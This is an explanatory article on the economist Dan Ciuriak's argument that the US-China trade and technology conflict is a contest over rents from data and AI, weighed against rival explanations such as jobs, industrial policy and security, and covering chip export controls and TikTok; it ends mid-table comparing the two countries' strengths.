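# Dan Ciuriak on the Geopolitics of AI and the US-China Technology Conflict

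## Who is Dan Ciuriak, and what is the data-driven economy?

Dan Ciuriak is a Canadian trade economist who studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) change the wealth of countries and the relations between them. His central claim is that large data sets, used with AI that makes predictions, became the world's most valuable productive asset around 2010, and that the United States and China are now fighting over the profits from data and from the newer kinds of AI that data made possible. He calls the economy that emerged around 2010 the data-driven economy.

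Ciuriak earned a master's degree in economics at McMaster University in 1977 and then spent 31 years in Canada's federal public service. He left in 2008 as deputy chief economist of the foreign affairs and trade department, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's profile page, *Dan Ciuriak*. The job included economic analysis for trade negotiations and litigation. He now runs a consultancy in Ottawa and is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, which he joined in April 2016. Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of the company behind the BlackBerry phone, founded CIGI and uses some of Ciuriak's vocabulary, as Mark Lowey (2026) reported in *Canada must make a course correction immediately*.

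Ciuriak's main texts on the subject are:

- *Digital Trade* (2018), a warning to Canada against treaty commitments on data whose effects nobody yet understood
- *The Economics of Data* (2018), a comparison of the new economy with standard theories of growth
- *The Data-driven Economy* (2019), a strategy for Canada built on owning data and intellectual property
- *Economic Rents and the Contours of Conflict in the Data-Driven Economy* (2019), revised in 2020, a history of conflict as a series of contests over profits from scarce assets
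- *The State Also Rises* (2020), with the economist Maria Ptashkina, on the larger role of government in a data economy
- *Technology Rents and the New Great Game* (2020), also with Ptashkina, on technology as the only prize big enough to explain the great powers' quarrel
- *The Geopolitics of the Data-Driven Economy* (2021), later revised, on the trade and technology war as a product of the new economy
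- *From Gatekeeper to Gameplayer* (2025), a long statement of the geopolitical argument, written for IE University in Spain
- *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data* (2025), an attempt to put a dollar figure on data
- *The Economics of the Data-driven Economy and the Demand for Antitrust* (2026), on why competition law struggles with data firms
- an article in RCMI SITREP's *If I Only Had a DIME* (2026), an issue of the Royal Canadian Military Institute's journal, on Canada's economic power in the age of AI

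### Economic rent

The whole argument depends on economic rent, which is profit beyond all costs, including the cost of capital, that a business earns by controlling something scarce. Suppose investors have put $100 million into a firm and could earn 8 percent a year elsewhere at similar risk. The firm sells $50 million of services a year and spends $40 million on wages, materials and other running costs, so its accounts show a profit of $10 million. Investors need $8 million of that to keep their money in the firm, and the other $2 million is rent.

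In a competitive market, rivals would enter and push prices down until the $2 million was gone. But if the firm has a data set that gives it $70 million in sales at the same cost, the rent becomes $22 million and lasts for as long as rivals can't obtain or copy the data set.

Ciuriak compared countries to players in the board game Monopoly. A player who only collects $200 for passing Go and pays rent at every stop eventually goes broke, so winning requires buying property. In the data-driven economy, he wrote, countries "will be either rent payers or rent collectors", and a country that wants to prosper has to think about which assets it owns as well as what it produces.

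### Five ages of capital

Ciuriak divides economic history into periods according to which asset yields the largest rents. He starts from Adam Smith's remark that in farming nature works alongside people, so land produces more than labour alone could. The table combines the dates in RCMI SITREP with the winners Ciuriak described in 2025 and 2026.

| Main asset | Approximate start | Who gained within countries | Which countries gained |
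|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Before the industrial era | Landed gentry | Continental powers of Eurasia |
| Industrial machinery | 1820 | Industrial cities and factory owners | Britain, later the United States |
| Intellectual property and computing | 1980 | University towns and graduate professionals | United States |
| Data | 2010 | Technology companies and their campuses | United States and China |
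| Machine knowledge capital | Late 2022 | Owners of leading AI models, data centres and chips | Countries with energy and capital to invest |

The amount of land is fixed, and each extra worker on it adds less output than the one before. More factories can be built, however, and up to a point their unit costs fall as they grow. Agriculture shrank from about half of national output to less than a tenth, workers moved to the cities, and politics became a dispute between labour and capital. Britain could project power abroad through factories, ports and trade routes without the territory that earlier empires had needed.

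Ciuriak dates the next shift to three American events. The Bayh-Dole Act of December 1980 let universities own patents on publicly funded research, the IBM personal computer came out in 1981, and cheap design and manufacturing software for it followed in 1982. Ordinary manufacturing became fiercely competitive, and the rents went to the owners of patents, copyrights and brands. Industrial towns declined while college towns flourished. Beginning with its 1989 agreement with Canada, the United States then used trade agreements to strengthen intellectual property protection abroad so that American owners could collect rents there too.

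Three technical events led up to the data age. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto developed deep learning, in which many layers of simple computing units learn patterns from examples. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and mobile phones began sending a continuous stream of data to remote servers. In 2009 Andrew Ng's team at Stanford ran neural networks on graphics chips, which perform many calculations at once and had become cheap because of video games. In 2010 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, told a conference in Barcelona that "we can literally know everything if we want to", in a speech that Ciuriak treats as the announcement of the new age.

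Ciuriak applies the word "revisionist" to data, though scholars of international relations usually reserve it for states that want to overturn the existing order. A leading power owes its position to the main asset of its time, and its firms and laws have grown up around that asset. When a more valuable asset appears, the leading power loses some of its advantage, and a country that invests early in the new asset can rise even if it never intended to challenge the existing order. Ciuriak wrote that the move to data erodes the established advantages of the advanced economies, above all the United States, and opens the way for competitors such as China.

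The figures only partly fit this. In RCMI SITREP, Ciuriak calculated that the American share of world output outside China rose from 22.8 percent to 28.7 percent during the data age. "Revisionist" therefore describes China's rise better than the fortunes of the United States, which gained heavily on the rest of the world.

Ciuriak makes an equally broad claim about effects within countries. He attributes Donald Trump's election to a loss of status among people left behind by the knowledge and data economies, including graduates who could not repay their debts. He supports this with narrative and offers no voting data.

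The scheme of ages is an interpretation, and nobody has tested it as a model. Ciuriak concedes that "history allows many narratives to be spun". He gives each age a "hockey stick", a sudden upturn in some indicator, but uses a different indicator each time: output for the industrial revolution, patents for the knowledge economy, the volume of data for the data economy, and the market value of the chip company Nvidia for the present age. Nvidia was worth about $280 billion just before ChatGPT appeared and later passed $5 trillion. Anyone free to choose a new indicator for each period will probably find one that rises sharply at the right time.

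Ciuriak also shifts the boundaries between periods. In 2019 he treated machine knowledge capital as a product of the data-driven economy. In his January 2026 essay, he describes it as a second phase of that economy in one sentence and a new economic age in another. His scheme is useful for asking who owns the scarce asset of a period, but much weaker as evidence that the asset caused a particular election or trade war.

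### Why data markets concentrate

Ciuriak lists four properties of data businesses, each of which can stop a market from working competitively.

Economies of scale come first. A firm must pay for server farms and for collecting and sorting data before it earns anything, but each additional user adds almost no cost. If the systems cost $1 billion, the cost per user is $100 with 10 million users and $1 with a billion.

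Economies of scope arise when one kind of data makes another more valuable. In Ciuriak's example, Google may know that someone is in Barcelona, is searching for restaurants at dinner time and has a history of looking for sushi. Each fact is worth little alone, but together they let Google target an advertisement well. He attributes the effect to the number of possible combinations. A thousand records contain about half a million possible pairs and two thousand contain about two million, so doubling the records roughly quadruples the pairs. But most pairs are useless, and the value of a data set need not grow nearly that fast.

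Many platforms also have network effects, meaning each user makes the service more attractive to others. A platform can charge users nothing, gather their data and earn its money from advertisers. A newcomer then has to have users before it can gather the data it needs to attract them.

Ciuriak is most concerned with information asymmetry, where one side of a market knows much more than the other. He compares it to "an industrial-strength 'sixth sense'". A firm that knows one passenger would pay $30 for a ride that others buy for $20 can charge that passenger $30 and keep the $10 the passenger would otherwise have saved. In older markets, inspections and guarantees narrowed such gaps. Ciuriak thinks the gap created by big data is irreducible, and he calls it the "original sin" of the data-driven economy because firms make their money from the same asymmetry that regulators try to correct.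 "Irreducible" may be too strong. Ciuriak himself notes that German regulators make dominant insurers share their risk data with competitors, so the law can narrow such a gap in at least one industry.

These properties reinforce one another in a loop:

1. A firm with more data trains better AI.
2. Better AI improves the service.
3. The better service attracts more users.
4. Those users generate more data, and the firm starts the next round further ahead.

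Ciuriak calls this the Matthew principle, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that those who have will receive more. He illustrates it with a 2002 conversation in which the writer Kevin Kelly asked Google's co-founder Larry Page how a free search engine could make money. Page answered that Google was really making an AI.

In 2018 Ciuriak wrote that the advantage from data "remains a hypothesis at the moment". He has since pointed out that the dominant data firms all arose in the United States and China, the two economies with the most data to collect. The loop would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. His 2018 paper, for example, linked the growth of the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba partly to the Chinese government keeping foreign rivals out.

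Ciuriak has also tried to measure the rents. He began with the rise in American business profits (strictly, net operating surplus) from 20.2 percent of output in 1980 to 25 percent in 2023. He then estimated how much of that rise came from traditional intellectual property, using what the US receives from abroad for patents and similar rights, and assigned the remainder to data. This put data rents at $610 billion for 2023, or about 2.2 percent of output. At a 10 percent return, that implies a stock of data worth about $6.1 trillion.

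Ciuriak presents this as a back-of-the-envelope figure. He warns that companies had moved intellectual property to tax havens, which distorts the receipts, and that algorithms probably earned part of what he credits to data. A more basic problem is that the method credits data with whatever the other explanation doesn't account for. His own 2018 paper argued that mobile capital and flexible labour markets had weakened workers' bargaining power, which would raise profits whether or not data contributed.

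### From prediction to machine knowledge capital

The AI of the data-driven economy was mostly predictive. It estimated what a person would buy, watch or click on, or whether a borrower would repay. Firms made money from those estimates mainly by selling to consumers, so a large population was an advantage. Generative AI produces text, images and computer code, and agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Ciuriak groups the two as machine knowledge capital, a form of capital that can substitute for human knowledge at scale. He says its era began with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

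The term "machine knowledge capital" is older than ChatGPT. It appears among the keywords of Ciuriak's *The Economics of Data*, and in 2019 Ciuriak described a new factor of production made up of "narrowly intelligent but hyper-competent AI programs" that would do office work. In his later and clearest definition, machine knowledge capital is to human capital what robots are to physical labour. He told investors in 2025 that anyone who trains one person has to start again with the next, whereas training one robot trains a million, according to the trade publication Benefits Canada. Machinery made manufacturing scalable in this way, and he expects generative AI to do the same for services, which make up 70 percent of Canada's output.

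Ciuriak has often said that such AI can be reproduced at almost no cost. This is true of copying a finished model, but running it uses electricity and time on expensive chips for every answer, and in RCMI SITREP he treats electricity as pivotal. He calls the data-driven economy light on capital spending and the new one heavy, although "light" is relative for firms that built some of the world's largest server farms. He also argues that generative AI "doesn't need people, it needs energy", so the change favours states with small populations, abundant energy and money to invest, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

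Ciuriak is less certain whether the new age will be as concentrated as the last. In June 2025 he saw room for hundreds of thousands of new firms to build industrial applications. A start-up can rent software through the cloud or buy a workstation with AI tools already installed, much as small firms bought personal computers in the 1980s. By January 2026 he had found little in the early years to suggest that the new age would be less concentrated. Many firms were developing applications, but a few still controlled the large training data sets, the leading models, the computing power and the channels for reaching users. Governments also had reasons to support those few firms as national champions.

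## Why does Ciuriak trace the US-China conflict to data and AI?

On July 6, 2018, the United States imposed the first in a series of tariffs aimed at China alone. By the following year it was also restricting what American companies could sell to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. Ciuriak explains both as a fight over the rents from data and AI. In March 2019 he set out an early version of this argument in *Geoeconomic Disruption*, his notes for a workshop at the Cato Institute in Washington. He wrote that the postwar trading order grew out of industrial trade that benefited all sides, but that data and AI had since given governments a strong reason to pursue the gains for themselves.

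Ciuriak developed the argument over several papers. It has five premises:

1. Data and AI promise very large rents worldwide.
2. The winner takes most of those rents, because data markets favour the firms that already have the most data.
3. Governments therefore have a reason to intervene, since their help can decide which country's firms collect the rents.
4. China entered the data-driven economy at the same time as the United States and could gather more data, whereas it had entered the knowledge economy about 30 years late.
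5. The United States, as the leading power, then tried to stop the challenger.

The argument about rents could apply to conflict between any two large economies, but China's timing ties it to this one. Ciuriak (2023) supplied figures on that timing in *Optimizing North American supply chains in critical technologies*. In 2021 China earned less than $12 billion abroad from its intellectual property, compared with $124 billion for the United States. But in 2022 Chinese mobile networks carried about 26 exabytes of data a month (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), compared with 6 in North America. By one estimate, China accounted for 52 percent of the world's online retail sales and the United States for 19 percent.

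Most of the gap in mobile data comes from population, since China has nearly four times as many people as the United States and Canada together. This is the advantage of size that Ciuriak means. The figures are limited as evidence for his argument, however, because they measure activity, and a country can generate a great deal of data without earning much rent from it. In 2020 Ciuriak described the rents as "prospectively at play", so the premise concerns what governments expected to win.

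### The part played by 5G

Ciuriak treats fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks as the trigger for the conflict. These networks connect machines and vehicles as well as phones, so they carry much of the data that AI systems would use. In *The Data-Driven Economy Raises New Challenges for Global Governance* (2022), he described US-China relations as a tacit alliance under George W. Bush and a mixture of friendship and enmity under Barack Obama. After China took the lead in 5G, in his account, relations deteriorated into "all-out economic war" under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In February 2023, he wrote that Huawei's advance had provoked an American reaction in 2018 that "started the tech war proper".

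Danilin, in *The U.S.-China Tech War*, instead dates the start of the tech war to 2019, when Trump imposed the first systematic sanctions on Huawei and another Chinese equipment maker, ZTE. If that date is right, the tariffs came first, and 5G explains the technology controls better than it explains the trade war.

### A major cause or the only one?

In the June 25, 2020 version of *Economic Rents and the Contours of Conflict in the Data-Driven Economy*, Ciuriak called data rents "a major (perhaps the major) trigger" of the US-China conflict. He and Ptashkina made a stronger claim in *Technology Rents and the New Great Game*, dated July 17. They argued that only technological developments offered a prize valuable enough to explain the conflict's scale, timing and form.

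Their title refers to the nineteenth-century rivalry between the British and Russian empires over Eurasia. Ciuriak returned to the comparison in 2025, writing that control of technology has replaced control of territory as the prize, and that the United States and China now use rewards and threats to enlarge their spheres of influence. He also expects bodies such as the G7 to have no more influence on this rivalry than the Concert of Europe, the group of great powers at the time, had on the earlier one.

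Because Ciuriak and Ptashkina say "only," they have to rule out every other cause. Their claim is also about technology in general, which includes far more than data. A dispute over aircraft engines or batteries would be about technology, but it would do little to show that data caused the conflict.

The June paper adds a historical pattern, matching feudal wars to land, mercantilist expansion to the profits of mass production, modern oil wars to resource rents, and recent trade disputes to intellectual property. Ciuriak said only that conflicts "can be seen as aligned with" contests over rents, which is a much weaker claim than saying rents caused them.

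It also contains a passage that complicates his case. As quoted in the blog post *Data driven economies, conflicts and international trade regulation* (2020), Ciuriak observed that China's consumer internet had grown up separately behind its "Great Firewall", which blocks many foreign sites. The main contest over rents from consumer data was therefore between the United States and the rest of the world, and "China is not in this picture". If so, the two powers cannot have been fighting directly over the enormous amount of data that Chinese shoppers and phone users generate. That data mattered as raw material for technologies that both countries could sell abroad or use for defence. The Chinese-owned video app TikTok has since brought China into the consumer contest, and the United States moved to force the app's sale.

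In *The Geopolitics of the Data-Driven Economy*, Ciuriak added that machine learning speeds up innovation, so governments act early for fear of falling behind. He also argued that countries take sides according to the assets they own. A country that is home to large platforms wants data to flow freely across borders and opposes foreign taxes on digital services, while a country that has only users wants to tax the platforms. A country's policy should therefore change as its assets change. In *Economic Doctrine Is in Flux*, a talk at Queen's University in Canada, Ciuriak (2021) pointed to the growth of China's cross-border data flows and said that China's interest in joining two Pacific agreements with rules on digital trade "should not come as a surprise".

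Assets explain these positions on data rules better than they explain alliances. In 2023 Ciuriak noted that Northeast Asia sides with the United States geopolitically while depending more and more on trade with China. American military protection is the more obvious reason for siding with the United States.

### Why governments intervene

The premise about intervention comes from the theory of strategic trade policy, which is government support or protection meant to win international rents for a country's own firms. Ciuriak cites a 1985 paper by the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer, who showed that a subsidy can shift profits from a foreign firm to a domestic one when only a few firms compete.

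As an illustration with numbers that are not Ciuriak's, suppose an American firm and a Chinese firm are deciding whether to enter a new market. A firm that has the market to itself earns 100, but if both enter, each loses 10. Each therefore wants to enter only if the other stays out.

Now the American government promises its firm 15 if it enters. If the Chinese firm enters as well, the American firm loses 10 in the market, receives 15 and ends up with 5. If the Chinese firm stays out, the American firm makes 115. The American firm will therefore enter either way. The Chinese firm can work this out and stays out, because it would lose 10 by entering. The United States spends 15 and its firm makes 115, so the country gains 100.

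If both governments pay, both firms enter. Each firm ends up with 5, but each government has spent 15, so each country loses 10.

| | China pays nothing | China pays 15 |
|---|---|---|
| **US pays nothing** | One country gains 100, and nothing settles which | US 0, China 100 |
| **US pays 15** | US 100, China 0 | US −10, China −10 |

A government that knows its rival has already committed the money does better to give up, because it then gets 0 instead of −10. Both governments lose when they commit before either knows what the other has done, or when each expects the other to back down. This is why speed matters so much in Ciuriak's account. A government can also win by making entry more expensive for its rival, which is how he interprets American moves to stop Chinese firms from buying technology companies.

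### The 2020 proposal for new trade rules

A rule forbidding both subsidies would prevent the outcome in which each country loses 10. Ciuriak and Ptashkina called for reform of this kind in 2020. They wanted multilateral trade and investment rules to restrain strategic behaviour and turn the rivalry into constructive technological competition, partly for the sake of small open economies caught in between. *The State Also Rises* added that the main powers would need a "new détente".

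But a ban on subsidies doesn't settle which country gets the 100, and the one that misses out has a strong reason to break the rule. If the two countries shared the gain equally, each would have 50. Ciuriak's June paper proposes sharing in its conclusion, which the blog post *The pace of innovation in the data-driven economy* (2020) reproduces. He asked governments to tone down their language about national security and values. He argued that they can bargain over rents but not over security or values, and that the World Trade Organization (WTO) already exists as a place to do it.

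In slides from December 2019 on a "WTO 2.0", Ciuriak (2019) proposed that data should flow freely on certain conditions, with exceptions for sovereignty and national security and provision for taxes or other ways of sharing the gains. In his 2021 talk, he put the value of the data that companies extract at $800 billion, which would yield $160 billion at a tax rate of 20 percent. That year's international tax agreement was to give the countries where customers live the right to tax about $125 billion of profits, which would yield $25 billion at the same rate.

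Ciuriak noted that American populists attack the technology giants at home while the United States defends them abroad, and he thought this would probably prevent an international accord.

The example also leaves out the firms and households that buy the product, who may gain from a foreign subsidy. Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Trade Wars and Industrial Policy Competitions*, built a model of seven major economies that includes those gains. They estimated that the best subsidy for China to give its high-technology industries, about 8 percent of sales, would raise welfare by 2.47 percent in China and 0.44 percent in the United States. The American gain would come mainly from cheaper inputs for producers. A tariff war between the two countries in these industries would instead lower welfare by 0.251 percent in China and 0.017 percent in the United States. The model covers industries whose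 costs fall as they grow, which is a different source of gain from a data monopoly. Still, it supports rules against tariff wars much better than rules against subsidies.

### Trade deficits and lost factory jobs

The most familiar rival explanation is that the United States wanted to shrink its trade deficit and bring back factory work. In *Help for the Heartland*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) describe the return of jobs to America as the tariffs' stated goal, but they found that the tariffs had not raised employment or earnings in the protected regions by 2023. This failure is weak evidence about motive, because a government can sincerely pursue jobs with a policy that doesn't produce them. It can also gain politically from trying. In a 2024 version of the study, Autor and colleagues found that residents of the more protected regions became more likely to vote for Trump's re-election.

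The choice of products is better evidence. The United States put an extra 25 percent tariff on 818 product lines in July 2018 and on another 284 that August. Ju and colleagues found that these tariffs were unrelated to how much the United States imported from China in each industry. The tariffs excluded phones and personal computers, the biggest imports, and did not track factory job losses from Chinese competition. They fell mostly on machinery and equipment that the United States rarely bought from China.

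From September 2018 onwards, the tariffs spread far beyond these products, and the jobs-and-deficits explanation becomes more plausible. In the Phase One truce of January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years to reduce the deficit. Ju and colleagues also calculated that if the United States had set tariffs purely for its own economic advantage in a tariff contest, it would have charged about 13 percent on Chinese high-technology goods. The average eventually reached 21.5 percent, which suggests the administration wanted more than economic gain.

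Ciuriak can reply that Biden kept up the economic conflict after Trump left office, and that Chinese competition had been destroying American factory jobs for years before 2018. But the election of Trump, who had campaigned against Chinese imports, explains the timing more simply. Ciuriak also traces that election to the data-driven economy, but a theory becomes very hard to refute when it incorporates rival explanations in this way.

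### Subsidies and intellectual property

The official American case for the tariffs concerned Chinese industrial policy. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, published the findings of an investigation into whether Chinese practices harmed American intellectual property and innovation. In justifying the tariffs, Lighthizer mentioned the Made in China 2025 plan 116 times, according to The Wire China's *Factory of Dreams* (2025). The plan, from 2015, aimed to build up ten advanced industries through subsidies, cheap finance and targets for domestic market share.

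The first tariffs closely match this complaint. Ju and colleagues found that the early increases were concentrated on products covered by the plan rather than on other manufactured goods. They concluded that the trade war was essentially a technology competition, which supports Ciuriak and Ptashkina's broad claim.

It gives less support to the narrower claim about data. The ten industries include information technology and robotics, but also ships, railway equipment, new materials and farm machinery. The complaint about intellectual property concerns the main asset of the knowledge economy, which China had entered late. In his 2021 talk, Ciuriak dated China's entry into both the knowledge economy and the data economy to about 2010, when its patent applications took off and its consumers were moving to smartphones. A dispute over patents would therefore have broken out at about the same time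 as one over data.

His best reply is that governments use subsidies when large rents are at stake, and in 2019 he cited Made in China 2025 as an example. The United States adopted the same methods in August 2022, when Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included large subsidies for American semiconductor manufacturing. Washington would hardly have done this if it had objected to subsidies on principle. Ciuriak could add that software and data are becoming part of older products such as cars, but in 2018 that was more a forecast than a description of the goods on the tariff list.

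### Security rivalry

Political scientists offer the strongest alternative to Ciuriak's account. Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim wrote in 2018 of an "innovation imperative". *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts* (Aggarwal and Reddie, 2025) summarises their idea that a dominant state intervenes aggressively when a rising power's technology threatens the dominant state's military edge or the international order it leads. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield had earlier described "security externalities", the military strength that a rival gains from trade. On this view, the United States would want to hold back Chinese technology even if nobody earned rents from it.

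Roberts, Choer Moraes and Ferguson (2019), in *Toward a Geoeconomic World Order*, describe how economic and security motives are merging, with governments treating economic policy as security policy and vice versa. Ciuriak accepts much of this. He calls data the "new plutonium" as well as the new oil, and says its military uses add security concerns to the economic rivalry. He and the security scholars differ mainly over which motive came first.

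Ciuriak's own chronology doesn't settle this. Obama's turn towards Asia included a new military doctrine, Air-Sea Battle, well before the fight over Huawei. Ciuriak could answer that the data age was beginning then too, and that China became a military threat because new technology let it catch up. But the same facts fit Kennedy and Lim's explanation equally well.

The targets of US policy are better evidence of its motive. Security rivalry explains little about tariffs on ordinary consumer goods, but it closely fits the later technology controls. An export ban costs American companies sales, so a government interested mainly in rents would need to believe that these losses protect larger profits later. Ciuriak can make that argument. But a contest over rents alone should have led Washington to target online shopping and digital payments, where China had its greatest lead in data. The United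 States instead concentrated on telecommunications networks and advanced chips, which matter for espionage and weapons. AI chips are also among the most profitable products in the world, so either explanation could account for the controls on them.

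## How does Ciuriak read the contest over chips, data and AI models?

In *From Gatekeeper to Gameplayer*, Ciuriak describes at length how governments treat technological leadership as a matter of national power and use the state to gain it or deny it to rivals. Many writers call the US-China contest "techno-nationalism" for this reason. Ciuriak doesn't use the word in that paper and writes instead about strategic behaviour and competition for rents.

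New America's *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism* describes a school of thought in which national security overrides other interests in technology policy, and warns that it endangers America's commitment to free expression. Officials can give up a belief if persuaded it is mistaken, but Ciuriak's vocabulary implies a different cause. He thinks governments respond to incentives, so new leaders and new ideas should change little while the economic rents remain.

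### The state as investor, regulator and rent seeker

In *The State Also Rises*, Ciuriak and Ptashkina argue that the data economy enlarges the state. Governments have to invest where private firms would invest too little, regulate the harms that data firms cause, and use their power to help their own firms collect rents abroad. The last two roles can conflict, because narrowing a firm's information advantage protects customers at home but may shrink the profits the firm brings back from other countries.

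Ciuriak's 2025 case for the state as investor starts from uncertainty. Ignoring interest, a company that spends $90 million on a new system must earn $10 million a year to recover the money if the system stays useful for nine years, but $30 million a year if a better one will replace it in three. Uncertainty also gives companies a reason to delay investing until they know more. Ciuriak concludes that fewer new firms enter and that investment shifts towards the largest existing ones. Governments can't hold on to their cash in the same way, and he thinks China is better able to act because it kept its state-owned enterprises while Western governments came to see themselves as rule-setters.

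American companies have since spent far more than this argument would suggest. In *Sovereignty by Download*, a 2026 essay for CIGI, Rohozinski reported that private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. The American figure reached about $286 billion in 2025, and the five largest American hyperscalers were forecast to spend $600 billion to $700 billion on capital investment in 2026. These figures exclude state money, which matters more in China. Ciuriak was right that the largest firms would do most of the investing, but fear of losing the race has so far outweighed the reasons to wait.

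### Why governments protect hyperscalers

A hyperscaler that dominates a global market collects rents from the whole world, and much of that money enriches its home country. In his January 2026 essay on antitrust, Ciuriak argues that this makes the largest data firms "prime candidates for government support rather than discipline". They are also the only data firms big enough to worry competition authorities. They encourage the support by presenting their own interests as the national interest.

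One of his examples is Nvidia's deal with a rival chip company, Groq, in December 2025. Nvidia paid around $20 billion for what was formally a non-exclusive licence, and Groq's founder, its president and many of its engineers moved to Nvidia. Ciuriak suggests that the companies may have chosen this structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and notes that the deal went ahead.

Washington also defends American platforms against foreign taxes. A platform can collect data in one country, process it in another and earn money from it in a third, without the physical presence that traditional rules require for taxation. Several American allies responded with taxes on digital services, and Washington threatened tariffs in return. Ciuriak thinks the dispute helped turn the United States from an ally into a "frenemy".

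But governments have also disciplined their champions during the technology war. Ciuriak's essay mentions that Joe Biden chose Lina Khan to lead the Federal Trade Commission in 2021, which observers read as an attempt to rein in the technology giants. China humbled its own technology executives, and Jack Ma of Alibaba disappeared from public view for some months. Leaders can see a giant company as a political threat at home even when it is an asset abroad. The claim that geopolitics now overrides antitrust therefore fits Donald Trump's second term better than the whole period since 2018.

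### Chips and export controls

A few companies dominate the main steps in making advanced AI chips.

| Company | Home | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | Manufacture of most of the world's advanced chips |
| ASML | Netherlands | The only machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light |
| Arm | United Kingdom | Basic processor designs that other companies license |
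| A handful of design-software firms | United States | Programs that engineers use to lay out and check a chip |
| Nvidia | United States | Most of the graphics chips used to train AI |

Nvidia and others design their own AI chips, so Ciuriak's claim that Arm dominates chip design is too broad. But his general point holds, and ASML's machines show why newcomers find it hard to compete. One of them has more than 100,000 components, and moving it takes 20 trucks, 40 freight containers and three Boeing 747s.

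This concentration gives governments leverage because a chip can't be made if any step is missing. Suppose one essential program accounts for 2 percent of a chip's cost. If only one company sells it, a government that can block the sale can stop production of the whole chip, whereas a chipmaker with five suppliers in five countries could buy from another.

In 2023 Ciuriak observed that most of the firms dominating these niches were outside North America. Washington could still put pressure on China because it controlled a vast stock of technology that newer technologies depend on. American rules also cover some foreign goods made with American tools, so they can limit what a factory in Taiwan makes for a Chinese customer.

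The United States used this power in October 2022, two months after the CHIPS Act. According to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*, the new rules restricted exports of chips and chip-making technology in order to undercut China's ability to make advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Silicon Showdown* reported that a third round in December 2024 targeted 140 Chinese companies, 24 categories of manufacturing equipment, three software programs and the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips.

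The controls made advanced chips scarcer in China, but Chinese companies kept developing strong models. Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes how Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, focused on new model designs because he knew access to the best chips would be limited.

Export controls can also help the industry they are meant to hold back. A ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China has much the same effect there as a Chinese ban on importing them, because it leaves those customers to Huawei and other local suppliers. China also had a large industry to build on. Its share of the world's chip production capacity rose from roughly 5 percent in 1995 to more than 25 percent in 2020, according to *The Geopolitical Rivalry behind US Chip Export Controls* (2025). Those figures cover all kinds of chips and end before the controls began, so they are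 weak evidence of whether China can replace the most advanced ones.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares current export controls with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. According to the study, the present controls are similarly porous. That is probably truer of chips than of ASML's largest machines, which are harder to smuggle because of their size.

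Smuggling has become a serious enforcement problem. Chaisse (2025), in *Intertwined economies, diverging systems*, an opinion article in the state-owned China Daily, cited a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden location trackers in high-risk shipments of advanced chips to prevent their illegal diversion to China. Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls, but it also suggests that the controls are hurting Chinese buyers, since they would have little reason to take the risk if they could legally buy equally good chips at home.

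### Data, TikTok and connected cars

For years the United States asked its trading partners to let data cross borders freely and not to require companies to store data locally. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for these demands at the WTO talks on electronic commerce. According to Ciuriak, Washington wanted open data flows while it "had the strong suit" and changed its mind when China's abilities grew.

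American platforms still dominated most markets outside China in 2023, however, and a government interested only in their rents would have kept asking for free data flows. The US trade representative's office said it changed course to leave room for domestic debate about regulating large technology companies. The reversal therefore supports Ciuriak's view that data policy follows national interests, but it fits less well with his claim that Washington shields its champions.

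The TikTok case bears on whether beliefs or incentives drive policy. New America's *How Techno-Nationalism Is Harming Tech Policymaking* attributes calls to separate the American and Chinese technology industries to a view of the rivalry as a zero-sum arms race. Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020. In 2024 Congress ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban, and in 2025 Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. Policy shifted while the rents changed little, so domestic politics clearly mattered. But the preference for a sale fits Ciuriak's theory well, because a sale lets new owners collect the American business's profits, whereas a ban would have dealt with the security risk by destroying that business.

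Security better explains the restrictions on connected vehicles, which send and receive data as they drive. The United States brought together its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the EU, Japan, South Korea and India to discuss the risks. It then announced restrictions on connection systems and automated driving systems from China and Russia, citing the risks of surveillance and sabotage.

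In *Cybersecurity, National Security and Trade in the Digital Era* (2019, rewritten in 2024), Ciuriak argues that trade law isn't ready for the security threat from connected devices. The security exception in world trade rules was written in 1947 for emergencies that governments can point to. A connected device, he writes, is a "loaded gun" already in place, and investigators may never be able to prove who used it. His examples include the pagers that Israel detonated remotely after Hezbollah had acquired them. He proposes renegotiating trade commitments and settling more disputes through diplomacy.

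But almost any connected product can count as a potential weapon. Ciuriak also mentions an allegation that Tesla disabled a Cybertruck that Russian forces were using in Ukraine. If that is grounds for concern, other countries could use the same reasoning to exclude American cars.

The campaign against Huawei's Ascend AI chips is better evidence for a contest over rents. In Ciuriak's account, the United States tried to ban the chips worldwide by threatening tariffs on countries that bought them. (The Commerce Department's warning in May 2025 relied on export-control law.) Chip companies have high fixed costs, so keeping Huawei out of foreign markets would leave it with fewer sales to pay for research and factories, and would leave more customers for Nvidia. Military security explains why Washington would keep advanced chips from China better than it explains why Washington would stop third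 countries from buying Chinese ones.

### The 2026 balance of strengths

Ciuriak called the competition between the United States and China highly asymmetric in both February 2023 and April 2026, but he listed different strengths each time.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2023** | 13,398 AI start-ups; 470 private companies worth at least $1 billion; control of key technologies | 1,936 AI start-ups; 170 private companies worth at least $1 billion; about half the world's industrial robots; 60 percent of 5G base stations; about 70 percent of the drone market |
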